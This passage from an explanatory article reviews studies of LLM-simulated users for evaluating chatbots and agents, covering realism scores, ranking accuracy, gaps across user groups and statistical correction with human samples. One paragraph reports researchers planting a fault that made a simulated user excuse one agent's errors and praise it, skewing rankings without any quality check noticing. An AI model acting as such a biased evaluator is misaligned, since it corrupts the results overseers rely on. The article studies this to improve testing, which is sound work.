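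The study has other limits. The participants were paid to play customers and had no real orders to return. All lived in the United States, and 89% spoke English as their main language. The researchers removed conversations that GPT-5 classified as ones where the person had not played the part properly, so the human baseline may be more orderly than real customer service. They warn that the results may not extend to open-ended social conversation, which they did not test.

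### Making the partner more lifelike

One remedy is to tell the model how people differ from it. For 50 of the tasks, Zhou, Sun and colleagues used their findings to prompt GPT-5-mini to reveal information gradually, vary its tone, express doubt, push back and show frustration after errors.

| | People | Usual prompt | More human-like prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Messages with a polite phrase | 11% | 44% | 28% |
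| Share of words in the first two messages | 32% | 43% | 38% |
| Messages expressing doubt | 6% | 7% | 13% |
| Messages expressing emotion | 1.3% | 1.3% | 0.7% |
| Messages with a long dash | 1.7% | 59% | 73% |
| ECE | – | 0.18 | 0.29 |
| USI | – | 70.9 | 64.6 |

The new prompt made the simulated customer less polite and slower to give information, as intended, but also twice as doubtful as people and no more emotional. Most of the fall in the index comes from D4, which counts rare words. A drop in emotional messages from 1.3% to 0.7% lowers the score for that habit by 30 points, although it affects fewer than one message in a hundred. The rise in ECE is more serious because it means the agent's success rate moved further from its rate with people. The experiment used only 50 tasks, so it doesn't rule out that a better prompt exists.

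Training on the right conversations can do more for realism. In *Evaluating Customer Simulators*, Veyret, Brabant and colleagues (2026) trained six small models, of at most about a billion parameters each, on 87,677 real technical-support chats from a telecommunications company. Each model then played both the customer and the support agent in new conversations. Sixteen of the researchers' colleagues compared pairs of conversations, some of them real, and cast 333 votes on which seemed more authentic and which had the more coherent customer. The researchers converted the votes into Elo ratings, which are also used to rank chess players.

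| Source of the conversation | Realism, people's votes | Customer's coherence, people's votes | Customer's coherence, judge model (out of 5) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real customers and agents | 1111 | 1056 | 4.52 |
| Qwen2.5-0.5B, trained | 1103 | 1064 | 4.82 |
| Llama 3.2 1B, trained | 992 | 944 | 4.77 |
| Gemma 3 270M, trained | 947 | 897 | 4.43 |
| GPT-4o-mini, prompted | 845 | 1036 | 4.98 |

The voters could hardly tell the trained Qwen model from real customers, and they found GPT-4o-mini the least realistic. The judge model gave GPT-4o-mini the highest score for coherence, above the real customers, but the judge was also GPT-4o-mini, so it may have favored its own output. A program trained to spot simulated conversations still identified Qwen's correctly 97.7% of the time, which suggests that Qwen's conversations differ from real ones in ways the voters missed.

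Veyret and colleagues compared customers, not support agents, so they don't show that the more realistic customer would lead a company to choose a different agent. Not all of the voters were experts in technical support, and some may have accepted a customer who sounds right but describes a fault that no real decoder has.

### Whether the order survives

Zhou, Sun and colleagues used only one agent in their main study, so they could not test whether simulated customers rank agents in the wrong order. Subtracting one agent's score from another's removes any exaggeration that is the same for both, but not errors that depend on what each agent does.

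Huang (2026) separates these two kinds of error in *Do Simulated Users Push Back Like Real Users?* The study takes real conversations in which an assistant either challenged or endorsed a user's stated opinion, and has models write the user's next message. Among real users who replied, 20.5% pushed back after a challenge and 8.2% after an endorsement. GPT-6 Luna, playing the same users, pushed back 27.1% of the time in both cases.

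Luna pushes back too often on average, but its failure to distinguish challenges from endorsements is a bigger problem for a test of flattery. Real users would resist a candid chatbot more than a flattering one, while Luna would treat them alike. It reacted mainly to whether the assistant was right, pushing back about half the time when a judge model considered the assistant wrong, even if the assistant was agreeing with the user Luna was playing. Claude Opus 5.5 and Claude Sonnet 5.5 pushed back far too often overall, but their reactions to challenges and endorsements differed about as much as people's did. Luna's result also depends on how pushback is defined. After a challenge, Luna often claimed that the assistant had misunderstood the request, and if 30–50% of those replies count as pushback, the shortfall shrinks to between 5 and 8 points.

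In *On Evaluating User Simulators for Interactive Agents*, Zhou, Hsu and colleagues (2026) directly tested whether simulated users rank AI agents in the same order as real users. They used 351 real sessions in which people built things such as web apps and games with an agent. Six simulated users replayed the sessions with nine agents, and the researchers compared the resulting order with one based on real users' reactions to the same agents in other sessions. They measured agreement with *Kendall's τ*, the number of pairs of agents in the same order minus the number in reverse order, divided by the total number of pairs, which is 36 for nine agents.

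The best simulated user, built with the method of Dou and colleagues, reached a τ of 0.67, meaning it reversed six of the 36 pairs. One based on Claude Sonnet 5 behaved more like real users and kept better to their goals, but its τ was 0.44, or ten reversed pairs. This suggests that a simulated user can resemble people more closely without ranking agents more accurately, although a difference of four pairs could be due to chance. The reference order is also imperfect, because a judge model inferred satisfaction from users' messages and the formula counts the end of a session in the agent's favour even if the user had given up.

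A simulated user can hide a difference between two agents. In one published pair of conversations, a user wanted a logo and a banner for a YouTube channel. One agent delivered both image files and the other supplied only instructions for making them with another program, but the simulated user called both results "perfect".

Zhou, Hsu and colleagues also planted ten faults in simulated users to test whether existing quality checks would detect them. In one, they told the simulated user to excuse a particular agent's errors and praise it more warmly. This changed the ranking, but none of the four earlier sets of checks detected the fault. The behavioural part of the USI detected none of the ten. A tester therefore can't infer from a good realism score that a simulated user is impartial.

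Claims about ranking also need to be tested on many systems. *AutoSim* (2026) used a simulated user to rank 12 search systems and obtained a τ of 0.66 with the official ranking, but the 95% interval runs from 0.30 to 0.90. This means the simulated user might put anywhere from 65% to 95% of pairs of systems in the same order as the official ranking. On two other collections of search questions, τ was 0.91.

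Some results clearly favour simulation. In *InterviewPlayground*, Ivey, Liang and colleagues (2026) tested five AI interviewers on three topics with 450 people and with simulated interviewees. The correlation between the two sets of results averaged 0.86 across 12 measures, such as how many leading questions an interviewer asked. It stayed high when the researchers changed the model behind the interviewees, even to one with four billion parameters. They designed the interviewees around six traits identified as important in research on interviewing, including memory and willingness to disclose, and matched the mix of traits to surveys of the human participants. A tester without such surveys may get less accurate results, and five interviewers is a small sample for any correlation.

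*PRISM-X*, the study in which flattery developed differently with simulated users, comes closest to social chat, because one of its four topics was emotional wellbeing. 530 people from 52 countries compared four chatbots without knowing which was which, and GPT-4o then repeated the experiment in the role of each person. *PRISM-X* reports that the simulation ranked the chatbots in broadly the same order as the people did. But the simulation predicted individual people's judgements far less well than their own repeated judgements did, and the simulated people were much more alike than the real ones.

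### One average, several kinds of user

If simulated people are too alike, they can represent the average user accurately but misrepresent many actual users. Seshadri and colleagues tested this with participants from the United States, India, Kenya and Nigeria, mostly in groups of about 40. They used 18 retail tasks, three from each of six difficulty levels, from tasks the agent had never solved in five runs with a simulated customer to tasks it had solved every time. This selection set the simulated success rate at 50%.

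With the American participants, the agent succeeded 45.2% of the time. This is close to 50%, but the average hides large differences between groups.

| Participants in the United States | Success with people | Difference from the simulated 50% |
|---|---|---|
| White speakers of Standard American English | 50.6% | +0.6 |
| Black speakers of African American Vernacular English | 39.4% | −10.6 |
| All | 45.2% | −4.8 |

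The success rate with the simulated customer matched the first group's but was far higher than the second group's. The difference between the groups remained after the researchers allowed for age, education and experience with AI. It was largest among people aged 55 and over, at 19 points, though only 22 Black participants were in that age group. Differences between the countries were smaller and could be due to chance.

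The study also found errors at particular levels of difficulty. On the tasks that the agent had never solved with the simulated customer, it succeeded 30.8% of the time with Americans. Part of this gap comes from how the researchers selected the tasks. An agent that solves a task 20% of the time has a one-in-three chance of failing five times in a row, so a second round with the simulated customer would also have produced some successes. The selection can't explain the gap between the two groups of Americans, who received tasks from the same set.

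Changing the simulated customer's prompt reduced the error for some groups and increased it for others. Telling the customer to be less polite lowered ECE for the Black American, Indian and Kenyan participants but raised it for the white American and Nigerian ones. Giving the customer an Indian name and city reduced the error for Indian participants by 7.9 points, while a Kenyan name and city increased it for Kenyan participants by 8.6. With only 18 tasks, some of these changes may be noise.

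The simulated customers would also have misled a developer about what to repair. The researchers examined 45 failed conversations of each kind and blamed the agent alone for 48.9% of the failures with simulated customers, but only 24.5% of those with people. Most of the failures with people began when the customer misunderstood something or followed only part of the instructions. Simulated customers rarely make such mistakes, so an agent that helps people notice them would score little better in simulated tests.

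### Correcting a simulated score with a few people

A tester who knows that simulated scores are too high can measure the error on a small human sample and subtract it. *Prediction-Powered Inference* (Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues, 2023) develops this idea for any setting where predictions are plentiful and real measurements are scarce. For averages, it is the difference estimator, an old technique from survey research. *Valid Survey Simulations with Limited Human Data* (2025) applies the idea to language models that answer questionnaires in place of people.

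For a chatbot, the tester runs simulated conversations in N situations, picks n further situations at random from the same source, and has both a person and the simulated user talk to the chatbot in each of those. The estimate is

average simulated score over N situations + average of (human score − simulated score) over n situations

Suppose 2,000 simulated conversations with chatbot A average 4.2. In 100 matched situations, people's scores are 0.6 lower on average than the simulated ones. The corrected estimate is 4.2 − 0.6 = 3.6.

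Its 95% interval is approximately

3.6 ± 1.96 × √(d² / n + s² / N)

where d is the standard deviation of the human-minus-simulated differences and s that of the simulated scores. The table assumes that d is 1.0, s is 0.8 and the standard deviation of the human scores is 1.2.

| Matched human conversations | Corrected estimate | Margin with the human scores alone |
|---|---|---|
| 25 | 3.6 ± 0.39 | ± 0.47 |
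| 100 | 3.6 ± 0.20 | ± 0.24 |
| 400 | 3.6 ± 0.10 | ± 0.12 |

The size of the human subset determines nearly all of the uncertainty. With 100 people, the margin would stay at 0.20 even if the number of simulated conversations rose from 2,000 to 20,000.

The gain is also modest. In this example, adding simulation makes the 100 human conversations as informative as about 140 without it. If the simulated scores followed the human ones less closely, the correction could add noise. *Which Metrics Save the Most Human Annotation?* (2026) describes how to prevent this by multiplying every simulated score in the formula by a weight λ. Setting λ = 1 leaves the formula unchanged, and setting λ = 0 removes the simulated scores. With a well-chosen λ, the result need not be less precise than one based on the human data alone.

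With the best λ and a very large number of simulated conversations, n human conversations give as precise an estimate as n / (1 − r²) would without simulation, where r is the correlation between human and simulated scores across one chatbot's conversations. In SimulatorArena, the best correlation for single maths conversations was 0.37. If r were that high, 100 human conversations would give the precision of 116. An r of 0.9 would give the precision of 526, but no simulated partner for social chat has come near that. The high system-level correlations don't tell us r, because they compare chatbots' averages.

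### What the correction requires

The human subset has to represent the users and situations the tester cares about. Correcting the simulated 50% from *Lost in Simulation* by −4.8 points gives the right average for the American participants but the wrong figure for both groups. The tester needs a separate correction for each group, and so needs enough people in each. *Industrializing Prediction-Powered Inference* (2026) presents a software library for such calculations and describes a version that corrects each group separately. For small subsets, it recommends intervals based on repeated resampling of the data. It also warns that an interval is valid only for a sample size fixed in advance, so a tester shouldn't keep adding people until the result looks decisive.

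The simulator must also be independent of the human scores used to correct it. For example, the iEval ratings would be a poor choice for correcting DEP because they influenced its scoring prompt. A tester who uses one set of human conversations to improve a role prompt needs another set for the correction.

Each chatbot also needs its own correction. Subtracting 0.6 from every score would leave the simulated order unchanged, even if that order is wrong. In the example at the start of this section, A scored 4.2 and B scored 4.0 with simulated users. If matched conversations give an average difference of −0.6 for A and −0.2 for B, the corrected scores are 3.6 and 3.8, and the order reverses. But with 100 people for each chatbot, the margin of error on the 0.2 gap between them is about 0.28, so the tester couldn't be confident that B is better. Reducing the margin to 0.2 would take about 200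 people for each.

### Dividing the work

Those numbers are the best argument for starting with simulation. A developer with ten versions of a chatbot would need 2,000 human conversations to compare them all at that precision. Simulated users can replay the same situations with every version overnight, and again after each change. If this narrows the field to two, the final choice needs only 400 human conversations. The developer should keep any version that comes close to the leaders, because a simulated user that reverses the order of a sixth of all pairs can easily eliminate the best one.

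Using simulated users built on different models reduces the risk that the result depends on one model's habits, but the simulated users may all share a fault, such as being too easy to satisfy. Zhou, Sun and colleagues therefore recommend having people repeat a smaller set of tasks that covers every domain and includes easy and hard cases, then reporting whether the ranking and the main conclusions hold. If the tester chooses that set deliberately instead of at random, a corrected average has to weight each kind of task by its share of the full test.

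Checking the results with real people matters most when the chatbots score closely, when the published claim is about people's experience, or when the users differ from those the simulator has been checked against. It matters less when the aim is to find faults. If a chatbot tells a simulated tenant that their worries are silly, the developer can read the reply and fix the fault without knowing how real tenants would have rated the chatbot on average.
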